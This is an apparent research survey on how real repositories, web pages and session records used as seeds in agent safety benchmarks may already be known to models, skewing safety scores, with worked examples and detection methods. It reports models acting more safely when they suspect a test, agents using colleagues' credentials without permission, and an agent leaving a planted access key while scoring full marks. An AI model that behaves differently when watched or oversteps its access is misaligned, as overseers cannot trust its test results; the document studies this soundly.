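# Contamination of Real-World Seeds in Agent Safety Benchmarks and Training Data

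## How real material becomes a test scenario, and how a model may already know it

Agent safety benchmarks are sets of tasks that measure whether an AI system behaves safely when it can take actions as well as write text. Builders often take real material, such as an open-source software project, a web page or the record of a working session, and add a danger to it, partly because an agent may behave differently in a plainly artificial setting than it would at work. Much of this material was public long before the builder chose it, and the model under test may have learned from it during training. Even an unpublished test may therefore contain material the model already knows. Researchers have measured the effects of such prior exposure mostly on tests of coding skill. Less evidence exists on safety tests, and much of what people conclude about them from the coding results is inference.

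*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model that reasons and plans, together with a memory and modules for perceiving its surroundings and operating tools. A coding agent, for example, reads the files of a software project, edits them and runs commands. Li and colleagues catalogue 40 safety benchmarks for agents from 2023 to 2026. They explain that tests made for chatbots are not enough because a filter can stop a harmful sentence but can't recall an email that an agent has already sent. Harm can also build up over a series of tool calls.

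Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict text and code that developers have gathered mostly from public sources. This material includes software repositories, which hold a project's code, documentation and history of changes. GitHub is the best-known host. The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, no material entered the training data, though outsiders can rarely check this.

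A seed is the real document, repository, web page or session that a builder starts from. The builder turns it into a scenario, the finished test item, by adding a task, the tools the agent may use, a hazard and a scoring rule. The hazard is the part that makes an unsafe action possible, such as a password in the wrong file or an instruction an attacker has hidden in a document. The safety score is the share of scenarios in which the agent avoids the unsafe action.

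### From a repository to a scenario

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, built a benchmark with the name CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), and their account of it covers every step. They first chose 20 GitHub repositories as seeds, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. A repository qualified only if it had a build file, a test suite and at least two closed issues that the researchers could reproduce, one a bug report and the other a feature request. (An issue is a ticket on a project's page, and it closes when the developers have dealt with it.)

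The researchers then set four tasks: install the project, run its tests, fix the bug from the closed report, or add the feature from the closed request. The hazard was malicious code that sends a secret to an outside server. They put it in the project's configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three, so that the agent would come across it while doing the task. One version had the code directly in that file, and the other had the file call a script deeper in the repository. For scoring, they placed a fake secret in a sandbox and ran a dummy server there. An attack counted as successful if the secret reached the server, and a second model read the transcript to check whether the agent had warned the user. With several phrasings of each request and several sets of standing instructions, the 20 repositories yielded 1,920 instances.

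CIPR therefore takes its code, tests, build files and issues from real projects, and invents the script, the secret and the server. Its entry requirements probably favor established projects, since those are more likely to have a test suite and a record of settled issues, and their closed bug reports usually have public fixes. One of the 20 is axios, a widely used JavaScript library. A current model's pretraining data probably included axios, though this is a guess.

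*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) tests for damage that agents do during routine work, such as changing files that nobody asked them to touch. Its 7,400 items are built from 115 real GitHub repositories taken from DevEval, an older public benchmark of 1,825 function-writing exercises. In the code-writing tasks, the agent gets the description of a function whose body has been deleted and must write the function again. In one of the file tasks, the agent must remove a stray file that was moved from one repository into a package of another. The original functions are public both in their repositories and in DevEval's reference answers.

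Other builders take much less from real material. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts from GitHub issue reports, a catalogue of typical software weaknesses (CWE) and the public register of individual vulnerabilities (CVE). Feng and colleagues turn each idea into a blueprint whose fields include the engineering task, the trap, the harmful path, the safe path and the evidence that will count as harm. A coding agent then builds a working repository and its services around the blueprint. Each of the 212 risk tasks also has a benign twin, the same kind of work without the trap, which lets the researchers distinguish an agent that avoided the harm from one that could not have done the job anyway.

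For *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote 455 task designs based on security incidents and on development and operations cases, then expanded them into 716 tasks set in synthetic projects. They call the designs "seeds", although a seed need not be based on a real project. In one task, a user asks the agent to reuse another person's login to unblock a job. A model cannot have been trained on a project that never existed, but its training data may well include the advisory that inspired the project.

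### Web pages and recorded sessions

A web page goes through similar steps, but the builder must first decide where to host it. *WebForge* (2026) reviews the options. Mind2Web, a set of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, scores agents on saved snapshots, which stay fixed while the real sites change. In one check, 12% of a sample of its tasks had expired within a year. WebArena hosts four self-contained web applications, and ST-WebAgentBench adds safety rules to them. Agents' completion rate fell from 24.3% to 15.0% when they also had to obey those rules. A third option is to use the live site, as *ClawBench* (2026) does. Human annotators identify the last request that would do something irreversible, and the test software blocks it before it reaches the server.

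*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) runs local copies of three real products: GitLab for code, OwnCloud for files and Plane for issue tracking. Its 356 tasks are invented, with 80 written by hand and the rest generated by a language model as variations on those. A model may know how GitLab works without having seen any of the projects or messages inside this copy. In roughly 35% to 49% of tasks, depending on the model, the agent failed before it reached the hazard, often because it could not navigate a site or log in. Such a run leaves no damage, so a careless scoring rule would count it as safe.

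Recorded work sessions are hard to reuse as tests because the user's later messages respond to what the recorded agent did, and a new agent may do something else. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) solves this by extracting from the recording what the user wanted, what would have satisfied them and what prompted each request. The new agent starts from the same repository and opening request, and a simulated user replies using the extracted information. The 89 tasks come from two public collections of coding sessions, and agents are scored on how well they do the work but not on safety. Someone building a safety benchmark could plant a hazard in the starting repository and keep the rest of the method.

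*AURA-Eval* (2026) uses a simpler method, freezing a recorded history just before a safety-critical decision so that every model is tested from the same point. Its 157 histories come from R-Judge, an older benchmark that drew on three earlier projects and added cases written by experts, so the seeds could have entered a model's training data from several sources. *AgentLens* (2026) uses more private material, building some scenarios from anonymised usage summaries of people who agreed to the data collection. The software in those chats may have been public even if the chats never were.

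### A running example

Suppose a builder writes 200 scenarios. In each one, a coding agent must fix a bug in a real repository, and a nearby file contains a credential (a password or access key) that belongs to a colleague of the user. The credential would open a database and make the fix easier to check, but nobody has given the agent permission to use it. The unsafe action is to use it, either by logging in with it or by copying it into the code. Well-known public repositories appear in 120 of the scenarios and obscure ones in the other 80. The builder invents every credential and keeps all 200 scenarios secret.

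The example is made up, but something similar happened in a real test. In one task of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the builders planted fake credentials, and a hidden check searches for them in the repository that the agent publishes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned the full score of 1.0 on the visible task. While working, it noticed credentials in the files and described them as "not relevant", and the repository it published still contained an access key.

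### Five kinds of contamination

Contamination is the general term for prior exposure that distorts a test score. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide it into five types according to the remedy that each one defeats:

- Direct contamination means that the test item itself, in any wording, is in the training data, and the remedy is to keep the item out of public view and filter it from training sets.
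- Derivative contamination means that the material behind the item is in the training data although the item is not, and the remedy is to control where the sources come from or to write items that require the model to combine several of them.
- Temporal contamination means that the outcome the item asks about became known before the training cutoff, and the remedy is to ask only about matters that were still unresolved on that date.
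- Distributional contamination means that a new item follows a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning, and the remedy is to vary details that should not matter, such as names and numbers, or to generate fresh items.
- Acquired contamination means that the agent obtains the answer during the test, from the disk, from the web or by breaking out of the test environment, and the remedy is to clean and isolate that environment, monitor its boundary and review the transcripts.

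The order matters because the usual remedy for each type does not remove the next. Angulo and colleagues also provide a form for evaluators to record the status of all five.

The same bug in the running example can fall under different types. If its ticket was already closed when the builder chose the repository, the public fix is part of the seed and the exposure is derivative. If the bug was still open then, but the developers fixed it before a later model's cutoff, that model's exposure is temporal. If the version history on the test machine contains a copy of the fix, an agent that looks it up there has acquired it.

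### Why secrecy does not protect a public source

Keeping a scenario secret can keep the finished item out of training sets, but it does not prevent derivative contamination, where a model has already trained on the material used to build the scenario. For example, a model developer collects and trains on code that a project published years ago. A benchmark builder then picks the same repository, writes a task and hides a credential in it. Angulo and colleagues call such a benchmark "contaminated upon creation".

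In their own example, a team builds a private clinical genomics benchmark from published case reports. No question leaks, but the case reports are in ordinary web crawls. The model can therefore recall which gene was linked to a patient's symptoms and answer correctly without the reasoning that the question was meant to test.

Angulo and colleagues distinguish direct from derivative contamination by asking whether holding out the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. If a translated or loosely paraphrased scenario reached the training data, holding out would have prevented this, so the contamination is direct, even though a search for matching text would miss the copy. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, to the level of GPT-4. If only the repository reached the training data,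 holding out the benchmark would not have helped, and the contamination is derivative. All 120 scenarios based on well-known repositories are open to derivative contamination. So are the 80 based on obscure repositories, wherever those were public, though the model is less likely to have retained much of them.

The medical case applies only partly to safety. A published case report contains the answer to the question, but a public repository contains the answer to only half of a safety scenario, the bug fix. The builder made up the other half, the colleague's credential, so the repository holds nothing about it. Angulo and colleagues define contamination as the arrival of information that correlates with the answer, and they exclude evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) because it conveys no such information. Knowledge of the repository could still change what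 the agent does near the credential. An agent that remembers the fix may never open the file that contains the credential, and one that remembers the file list may notice an addition. These possibilities remain to be tested, and the taxonomy does not establish how often they occur or whether they raise or lower a safety score.

### The source, the scenario and the safe response

To say that a model "knows" real material means only that training has left something in the model that it can reproduce or use.

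The model may know the source material even if the scenario has been kept secret. In the running example, it might know the layout of the repository, the faulty function and perhaps the developers' own fix.

The model may know the scenario, meaning the builder's task, where the credential is placed, and possibly the scoring rule. A model could learn these only if the test item leaked, so keeping the item private does help. A model with this knowledge could avoid the credential because it had learned where the trap is, and its score would be weak evidence of how it treats credentials elsewhere.

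Or the model may know the safe response, which is to leave a colleague's credential alone unless it has permission, and to ask for its own access or report that it cannot finish the check. Developers want models to learn this, and learning it from many other situations is not cheating. Angulo and colleagues argue that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach the score through something other than the claimed capability. Here the claimed capability is following a general rule about credentials, so a memorised reply to scenario 37 would count as contamination.

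A model can have any one of these without the others, and even a model that knows the safe response may not act on it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that every coding agent tested carried security flaws over from existing code. In later reviews, the agents identified the flaws they had introduced 69.9% of the time on average. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model can do and what it does. Claude Opus 4.8, working through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the benign twin tasks but caused verified harm on 20.9% of the risk tasks that counted. Neither experiment measured familiarity with the seed, but both make it hard to infer what a model knows from its safety score.

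If the agent in the running example scores differently on the 120 well-known repositories than on the 80 obscure ones, leaked scenarios are an unlikely cause, because the builder guarded all 200 alike. The rule about credentials is also the same throughout. The remaining explanations are the model's knowledge of the source and other differences between famous and obscure projects, such as size, tidiness and documentation. Fame is only a rough guide to exposure, because the model's developer may have filtered out a famous repository or trained on several copies of an obscure one. A seed should be called "familiar" only when there is evidence that the particular model has learned its content.

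## How a familiar seed can raise or lower a safety score

A familiar seed could raise a safety score if the agent remembers the fix, notices that someone has added a file, or navigates so quickly that it never encounters the hazard. It could lower the score by making the agent better at carrying out the harmful action. These effects on safety scores are hypotheses. Coding and security tests provide evidence for some of the steps involved, but no published experiment appears to have measured how familiarity changes an agent's safety score.

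### Recalling the fix or the flaw

In the running example, an agent that remembers the developers' public fix can open the faulty file, write the fix and stop. It has little need to check its work against the database, so it has little reason to use the colleague's credential. The run counts as safe even though the agent never decided whether to use the credential.

Models remember bug fixes. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public GitHub projects. They gave models a task's ID and parts of its description, but no access to the code. Human experts then checked the answers for details that weren't in the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of prior exposure on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall parts of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18%.

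A model may also have memorized the code from before the fix. Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2025), in *SecRepoBench*, built 318 tasks from 27 public C and C++ projects. In each task, they removed a piece of code that the developers had once changed to fix a vulnerability, and the model had to write it again. They then ran the completed code on an input that had crashed the old version. Some models reproduced the developers' code word for word, either the vulnerable version or the patched one. When they renamed one local variable in each task, they found no more exact copies. Memorization could raise the security score if a model copied the patched version, or lower it if the model copied the vulnerable one. *SecRepoBench* gives no security scores for the tasks with the original names, so the size of the effect is unknown.

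Published incidents could work the same way. A model trained on the report about a famous data leak may repeat the report's recommended precaution and still miss a similar danger that nobody has written about.

An agent that recalls the public fix would go to the right file with almost no searching and write a fix that matches the public one in details the task leaves open, such as variable names or the wording of a comment. If the seed is an incident, the agent might mention the precaution before it has seen anything that calls for it. The credential would not come up in the transcript of an agent relying on recall, while an agent that deliberately left it alone would more likely have opened the file containing it and might have told the user that it needed its own access. A scoring rule that checks only whether the credential was used gives both agents full marks.

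### Noticing what the builder added

A model that has memorized a project's files may detect one that doesn't belong. If the original repository never contained a colleague's login details, the model could infer that someone planted them to test it. It may then act more carefully than it would in real use, which would make its safety score too high.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) updates a tool that tests an AI model by having another model play the user and simulate the environment. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of cues that can reveal a test. Some are part of the risk being tested, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information, and builders can't remove them without changing what the test measures. Others are avoidable flaws in the environment, such as inconsistent tool responses or an obvious honeypot (a temptation planted to see whether the model takes it). A mismatch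 between a repository and the model's memory of it would be one of these flaws, but builders could easily miss it if they know the project less well than the model does.

In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed awareness of a test. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions was 29% with awareness and 38% without. Three models account for all but one of the 397 aware episodes. Their rates with and without awareness were 24% and 39% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 25% and 38% for Kimi K3, and 57% and 63% for Qwen3.8-27B.

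This is a correlation, and the different test settings could explain part of it. *SayDo* tests models in settings that range from an imagined situation in a chat to control of a simulated robot, and models often behave more safely in the chat. On a hazardous task involving a fridge, for example, 18% of episodes were unsafe in the chat and 50% in the simulation. If models also suspect they are being tested more often in the chat, awareness would correlate with safe behavior even without causing it.

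Anthropic's own experiment suggests the effect may be smaller. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, the rate at which Claude models voiced awareness of a test fell by a median of 47.3%, but most of the models tested misbehaved about as often as before. The experiment measured only voiced awareness, so it may have missed cases where a model suspected a test without saying so. Neither experiment used a repository that was familiar to the model and had been altered by the builder.

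The clearest sign in a transcript would be the agent remarking that the credential file is not part of the original project. The agent might also look up the file's history or describe the credential as planted. These signs make this explanation more plausible when they come before the safe choice, but their absence can't rule it out.

### Taking a shorter route past the hazard

An agent has to search an unfamiliar project and may open the file that contains the credential while doing so, but it can skip much of that search if it already knows the project.

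Chen and colleagues measured how much less an agent may search when a repository is familiar. They disguised repositories by changing names, the order of the code and other surface features without changing the software's behavior. In one task from Django, a widely used web framework, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times. In the two models whose extra actions they categorized, more than 80% of those actions were exploration, such as searching, reading files and running small checks.

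An agent can get a higher safety score in familiar repositories just because it opens the credential file less often. Let e be the share of runs in which the agent opens the file, and u the share of those runs in which it then uses the credential. The safety score is 1 − e × u. As an invented example, suppose u is 0.4 in both familiar and unfamiliar repositories. If the agent opens the file in 75% of runs in unfamiliar repositories, its score there is 1 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 70%. If it opens the file in only 25% of runs in familiar ones, its score there is 90%, which is 20 points higher even though the agent is just as likely to use the credential once it has opened the file.

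Whether a shortcut avoids the hazard depends largely on where the hazard is. In CIPR, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, the agent needed the poisoned file for its task, so a shortcut would rarely avoid it. A credential in a neighboring file is much easier to miss. Similarly, when Anthropic made the temptations in Petri less prominent and moved them later in the conversation, some models missed or ignored them and never engaged with the intended risk.

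A shorter route can also lower an agent's score. If a contributor's guide forbids using another person's access key, an agent that skips the guide may use such a key without knowing the rule.

Builders can detect this route by recording which files the agent opens. If they then report e and u separately, readers can see whether a high score comes from good decisions or from runs in which the agent had no decision to make.

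### Being better at the harmful task

Familiarity with a seed can lower an agent's safety score by making the agent better at carrying out a harmful action. To use the credential in the running example, an agent has to find the database's address and connect to it correctly. An agent that already knows how the project connects to its database may manage this at once, while another tries the credential, fails to connect and gives up. If the scoring rule counts only successful logins as unsafe, the second agent gets the better score, even though it was just as willing to misuse the credential.

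Agents also often fail before they reach the hazard, as in the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues. If knowing the source material helped them get further, they would have more chances to act unsafely. Familiarity could also help an agent carry out a plainly harmful request, such as an attack on a known vulnerability, because the model may have read a public account of how to do it.

Transcripts from unfamiliar repositories would contain more wrong addresses and abandoned attempts, while in a familiar repository the agent would use the right command or setting the first time without looking it up. A builder can also check how often the agent completes a harmless version of the same work, as Feng and colleagues did with their benign twins. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogue, 24 lack such a check and report only safety.

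### How much the score changes

The overall effect depends on how many seeds are familiar and how differently the agent behaves with them. Let f be the share of scenarios with a familiar seed, s_known the safety score on those scenarios, and s_unknown the safety score on the rest. Then:

score = f × s_known + (1 − f) × s_unknown

If familiarity is the only relevant difference between the two groups, the score without it would have been s_unknown. Subtracting this gives the distortion:

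distortion = f × (s_known − s_unknown)

In the running example, suppose the model has learned the repositories behind all 120 well-known scenarios and none of the other 80, so f = 0.6. If s_known is 0.90 and s_unknown is 0.70, the agent is safe in 108 of the 120 familiar scenarios and 56 of the 80 unfamiliar ones. Its score is 164 out of 200, or 82%, which is 12 points above the unfamiliar rate. If s_known is 0.60 instead, the agent is safe in 72 familiar scenarios and still 56 unfamiliar ones, so its score is 64%, or 6 points below the unfamiliar rate.

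The distortion can also change how models rank. Suppose two models score 90% on familiar seeds and 70% on unfamiliar ones, but 60% of the repositories were in one model's training data and only 20% were in the other's. Their overall scores are 82% and 74%, and the 8-point gap comes entirely from that difference in training data.

An average can also hide the effect. If familiarity raises the score to 0.90 in half of the 120 familiar scenarios and lowers it to 0.50 in the other half, their average is still 0.70. The overall score stays the same even though familiarity has changed the agent's behavior in most of the benchmark.

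### Why famous and obscure repositories are not a fair comparison

In the version of the example with 90% and 70%, the 20-point gap is probably not due to chance, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 to 31 points. But familiarity may not be the cause. Famous repositories often have more files, so an agent is less likely to stumble on any particular one. They may also have better tests, which let the agent check its fix without the database, or clear documentation on who may use which access key.

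The formula uses the score that the agent would get on the *same* famous repositories if it did not know them. The score on obscure repositories is only a proxy for this. Suppose the agent would score 85% on the famous repositories even without knowing them, because those repositories are tidier. Familiarity then adds 5 points on those scenarios and distorts the whole score by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. Comparing famous with obscure repositories would give an estimate of 12 points.

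Comparing old material with new has similar problems. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) notes that a test limited to vulnerabilities published after the training cutoff leaves out older techniques, which still matter because company networks often contain old systems. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of simulated break-ins, compares vulnerabilities disclosed before the cutoff with a group that includes both later disclosures and vulnerabilities that never appeared in the public register. Any difference in results between the groups could be due to the kind of vulnerability as much as its date.

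The new group may also be tiny. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had 16 results per setting on vulnerabilities newer than the models' cutoffs, but these covered only three distinct vulnerabilities. The paper deliberately does not report success rates before and after the cutoffs, because the comparison would have counted the same few cases repeatedly and could not have separated the effect of recency from those of platform and difficulty.

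### A comparison that would isolate familiarity

A better experiment would run each scenario twice, once in the original repository and once in a disguised copy that works the same way. Size, quality and documentation would then be nearly the same in both runs. But the disguise could affect behavior by itself. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that even small changes to a prompt can determine whether the resulting code is secure. The experiment therefore also needs seeds newer than the model's training cutoff, since neither version of them should be in its training data. Any difference in behavior between the two versions of those seeds is a side effect of the disguise.

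With invented safety scores, the results might look like this:

| Seeds | Original | Disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than the cutoff | 90% | 78% | −12 points |
| Newer than the cutoff | 75% | 73% | −2 points |

The disguise lowers the score by 2 points on new material, which the model could not have recognized, and by 12 points on old material, which it could have. Familiarity would account for the 10-point difference, assuming that the disguise has the same side effects on old and new material and that it stops the model from recognizing the source.

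Chen and colleagues ran such a comparison for coding ability. On the older tasks, the disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's average number of actions by 76%. On 110 tasks created after the model's release, the increase was 8%. The pass rate fell only on the older tasks. These results are consistent with the model using its knowledge of the older repositories to navigate them. We can't infer from this whether the model would have treated a credential differently.

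In that experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the extra work on the new tasks was greater in long-standing, widely used repositories. Using a bug report from last month therefore does not guarantee that a seed is unfamiliar. Anyone repeating the experiment with safety scenarios should use new projects or count new tasks from old projects separately.

For each run, the builder would record the safety score, whether the agent reached the hazard, whether it finished the task and whether it mentioned a test. If disguising the seed lowers the score only because the agent opens the credential file more often, the likely explanation is that the agent took a shorter route in the original runs. If the agent opens the file equally often but misuses the credential more, the builder should check the original runs for signs that it suspected a test.

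### What tests on known and new vulnerabilities have found

No one has yet published this comparison for safety scores. Li and colleagues classify agent safety benchmarks by six features, and prior exposure to the source material is not one of them. They found no benchmark designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves the same when a task appears in a different but equivalent form.

The most closely related large experiments measure how well agents can attack software. They compare vulnerabilities that were public before a model's training cutoff with newer ones, so they offer some evidence on whether familiarity makes an agent better at harmful tasks.

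*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets the code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) uses 100 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Its agent sees the developers' repair and must write a program that triggers the original flaw. The researchers tested two configurations, Medium and XHigh.

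| Test and model | Success on older vulnerabilities | Success on newer vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| *CyberGym*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| *CyberGym*, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| *CyberGym*, o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |
| *Patch-to-PoC*, Medium | 48.3% (28 of 58) | 45.2% (19 of 42) |
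| *Patch-to-PoC*, XHigh | 58.6% (34 of 58) | 52.4% (22 of 42) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. *Patch-to-PoC* also checked that the two groups were alike in ways that affect difficulty. For example, flaws that depend on the exact timing of events, which are harder to reproduce, made up 24.1% of the older group and 23.8% of the newer one. This makes the comparison fairer than a simple split by date, though it can't account for every difference.

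The results are evidence against a very large advantage from familiarity, but they don't rule out effects as large as the one in the running example. A rough calculation from the XHigh figures gives a 95% confidence interval from 14 points worse to 26 points better on older vulnerabilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *CyberGym*, the interval is from about 8 points worse to 6 points better, which is wide for a success rate of 12%.

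Anything the models remembered may also have added little in *Patch-to-PoC*, because every agent was given the fix. When the researchers removed the developers' explanatory messages but left the changed code, success fell from 56% to 39% for XHigh and from 47% to 36% for Medium, so agents do benefit from such information when they receive it during the test. Many of the older vulnerabilities also had public write-ups. The similar success rates before and after the cutoff therefore suggest that the models either hadn't retained the write-ups in a usable form or gained little from them beyond what the test already supplied.

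*CheckerBench* (2026) comes closer to separating recognition from performance. Its agents write programs that search code for a given type of vulnerability. On 100 tasks, it compared paraphrased versions that kept the original names in the code with versions that replaced them. Recognizing a vulnerability helped much less than one might expect. Without the original names, the models' accuracy in identifying the exact vulnerability fell by 7 to 9 points, but their success at the task fell by only 3 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

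The closest evidence on safety behavior comes from guard models, which classify prompts as harmful or harmless. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. In all the gaps it highlights, accuracy was higher on the public prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 57.2 points lower on the new prompts, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored 6.5 points lower. But the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones placed the harmful request in a plausible context, so a classifier that had not memorized the public prompts could also do worse on the new ones. These models also only label text, so even a result without this problem would not show how an agent acts when, for example, it finds a colleague's password.

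## Finding out whether a model has seen a repository or page

Developers of closed models rarely publish a list of their training data, so a benchmark builder usually has to infer which seeds a model was trained on. Comparing dates or searching public datasets takes little work, but it shows only that the model could have been trained on a seed. Querying the model can show that it learned something from the seed, but these tests take more work and are easier to get wrong. Researchers have validated them on code and ordinary text, but not on safety scenarios. That gap matters less here than it does for safety scores, because what a model learned from a repository doesn't depend on the hazard that a builder adds later.

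### Dates and public copies

The easiest check is to compare the seed's date with the model's training cutoff. A repository has several relevant dates, so if a project began in 2015 and its bug was fixed last month, the model may know most of the code but not the fix. Some model developers don't publish a cutoff. For their models, *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the cutoff fell three months before release, which is a guess.

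Next, the builder can search open collections of training data. The Stack v2, the largest public dataset for training models on code, contains about 7.5 million Python repositories and 8 million Java repositories, and its cutoff is September 2023. Wu and colleagues searched it for the repositories behind six bug-fixing benchmarks. It contained every repository for four of the benchmarks, and 97.8% and 85.2% of the repositories for the other two. It also contained the developers' fixes for 62% to 79% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark.

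A search by project name can miss copies. Anyone can fork a public repository, which creates a copy under another account, and companies often mirror projects or paste them into their own code. Wu and colleagues found fixes that were no longer in the original repository at the cutoff but were still in The Stack v2, which they attribute to outdated clones and forks. These cases made up about 3% of the tasks in the Python benchmarks and about 10% in the Java ones. Searching for a distinctive line of code as well as the project's name can help find such copies.

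For web pages, the nearest equivalent is Common Crawl, a public archive that many training sets draw on. Its index lists each address captured and the date of capture. Like a search by project name, a search by address can miss copies of the text republished on other sites.

A closed model may have seen a repository or page that is absent from these collections. Its developer may have copied GitHub more recently or more completely than the makers of The Stack v2 did, or bought data that nobody else can inspect. The model may also have learned about a project from its documentation, tutorials or forum posts. Conversely, a developer may have excluded a repository that is in every open collection, for example because of its license. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) relied on such exclusions when they chose the 18 source repositories for *SWE Atlas*. All 18 have copyleft licenses, which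 require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The researchers reasoned that developers of proprietary models were unlikely to have trained on them, which may be right but is an assumption about company policy.

GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, are weak evidence of whether a model has seen a repository. Adkins and Trapaidze (2026), in *The Recall Trap*, compared two ways of choosing code excerpts for a model's prompt. To test whether memorization explained why one worked better, they checked whether its advantage grew with a repository's stars, and found almost no relationship (a rank correlation of about 0.12). The advantage was 9 points in astropy, which has about 4,000 stars, and 10 points in scikit-learn, which has about 60,000. But all the repositories were popular ones from SWE-bench Verified, and Adkins and Trapaidze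 acknowledge that the model may have known all of them well.

### Asking the model to recall a fix

A direct way to test for familiarity is to ask the model for details it could hardly guess. The best-known example is OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, hidden tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. That information is in Django's public release notes, so knowledge of the seed seems to have helped with the test.

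OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, tests and "gold patch" (the developers' own fix), and up to 15 turns to try different prompts. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained. Where the evidence of contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

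In one of those examples, GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only a task ID and asked for the description and the fix. Gemini described both, including the new pattern for valid user names and the line numbers of the change. In another, GPT-5 told Claude Opus 4.5 that an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library, concerned the automatic conversion of certain arrays. Claude named the file and the method, quoted a comment from the code word for word and reproduced the four lines the fix had removed.

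The example for GPT-5.2 is less convincing. The prompt included the hint that something "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". A good programmer could guess from this that the fix stops early if there is no username. The model also named the right class and method and added the same check for a missing password, which is harder to guess but not impossible.

The audit shows that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish a count. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, where no model reproduced a complete fix. This suggests that the procedure doesn't find strong contamination in every benchmark.

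Chen and colleagues report shares from an experiment in which human experts revealed each task description in pieces, from broad to specific, and decided after each answer whether to reveal more or press for concrete details. They sorted the results into four levels: no useful recall, recall of the affected files or functions, recall of the logic of the repair, and recall of lines from the patch or its tests. The figure of more than 65% covers all three levels of recall, and the figure of more than 18% covers only the last.

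The lower figure is the stronger evidence because file names are often easy to guess. A bug in checking user names, for example, is probably in a file with a name like validators.py. A repeat of the experiment should include issues opened after the model's training cutoff. If the experts also report "recall" on 20% of those, guessing could explain a similar share of the older ones.

A builder of safety scenarios would need to change the prompts, because a secret scenario has no public ID like SWE-bench's django__django-11099. That ID appears in the public benchmark and also contains the project's name and a pull request number, so a model could answer correctly from memory of either the benchmark or the project. The builder should instead give the project's name and the title of the public issue, then ask for the fix. The prompt should leave out the invented credential and the wording of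 the task, because the model's provider may store the prompt, and the scenario would then no longer be secret.

A single exact answer to a hard question can be good evidence that a model has seen a repository or page. Failure to recall the text is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the model may refuse to recite the text or may need a prompt that nobody has tried.

### Comparing the agent's code with the original

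A builder can check how much of the original code an agent reproduces while working, instead of asking the agent for it. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a written specification and an empty workspace and had them build a complete program. Each of the 186 tasks came from a real GitHub repository. The agents had no network access, so they could not download the original.

Ding and colleagues measured copying with 12-gram containment. They split each code file into tokens (names, symbols and other small units) and took every run of 12 consecutive tokens. A file with 100 tokens has 89 such runs. If G₁₂ is the collection of runs in the agent's code and R₁₂ the collection in the original repository, then:

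containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

This is the share of the agent's runs that also appear in the original, with repeated runs counted as often as they match. If 60 of the 89 runs in the example match, containment is 67%. The results, from one attempt per model at each task, varied widely:

| Model | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
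| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight other models | 11.1% to 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

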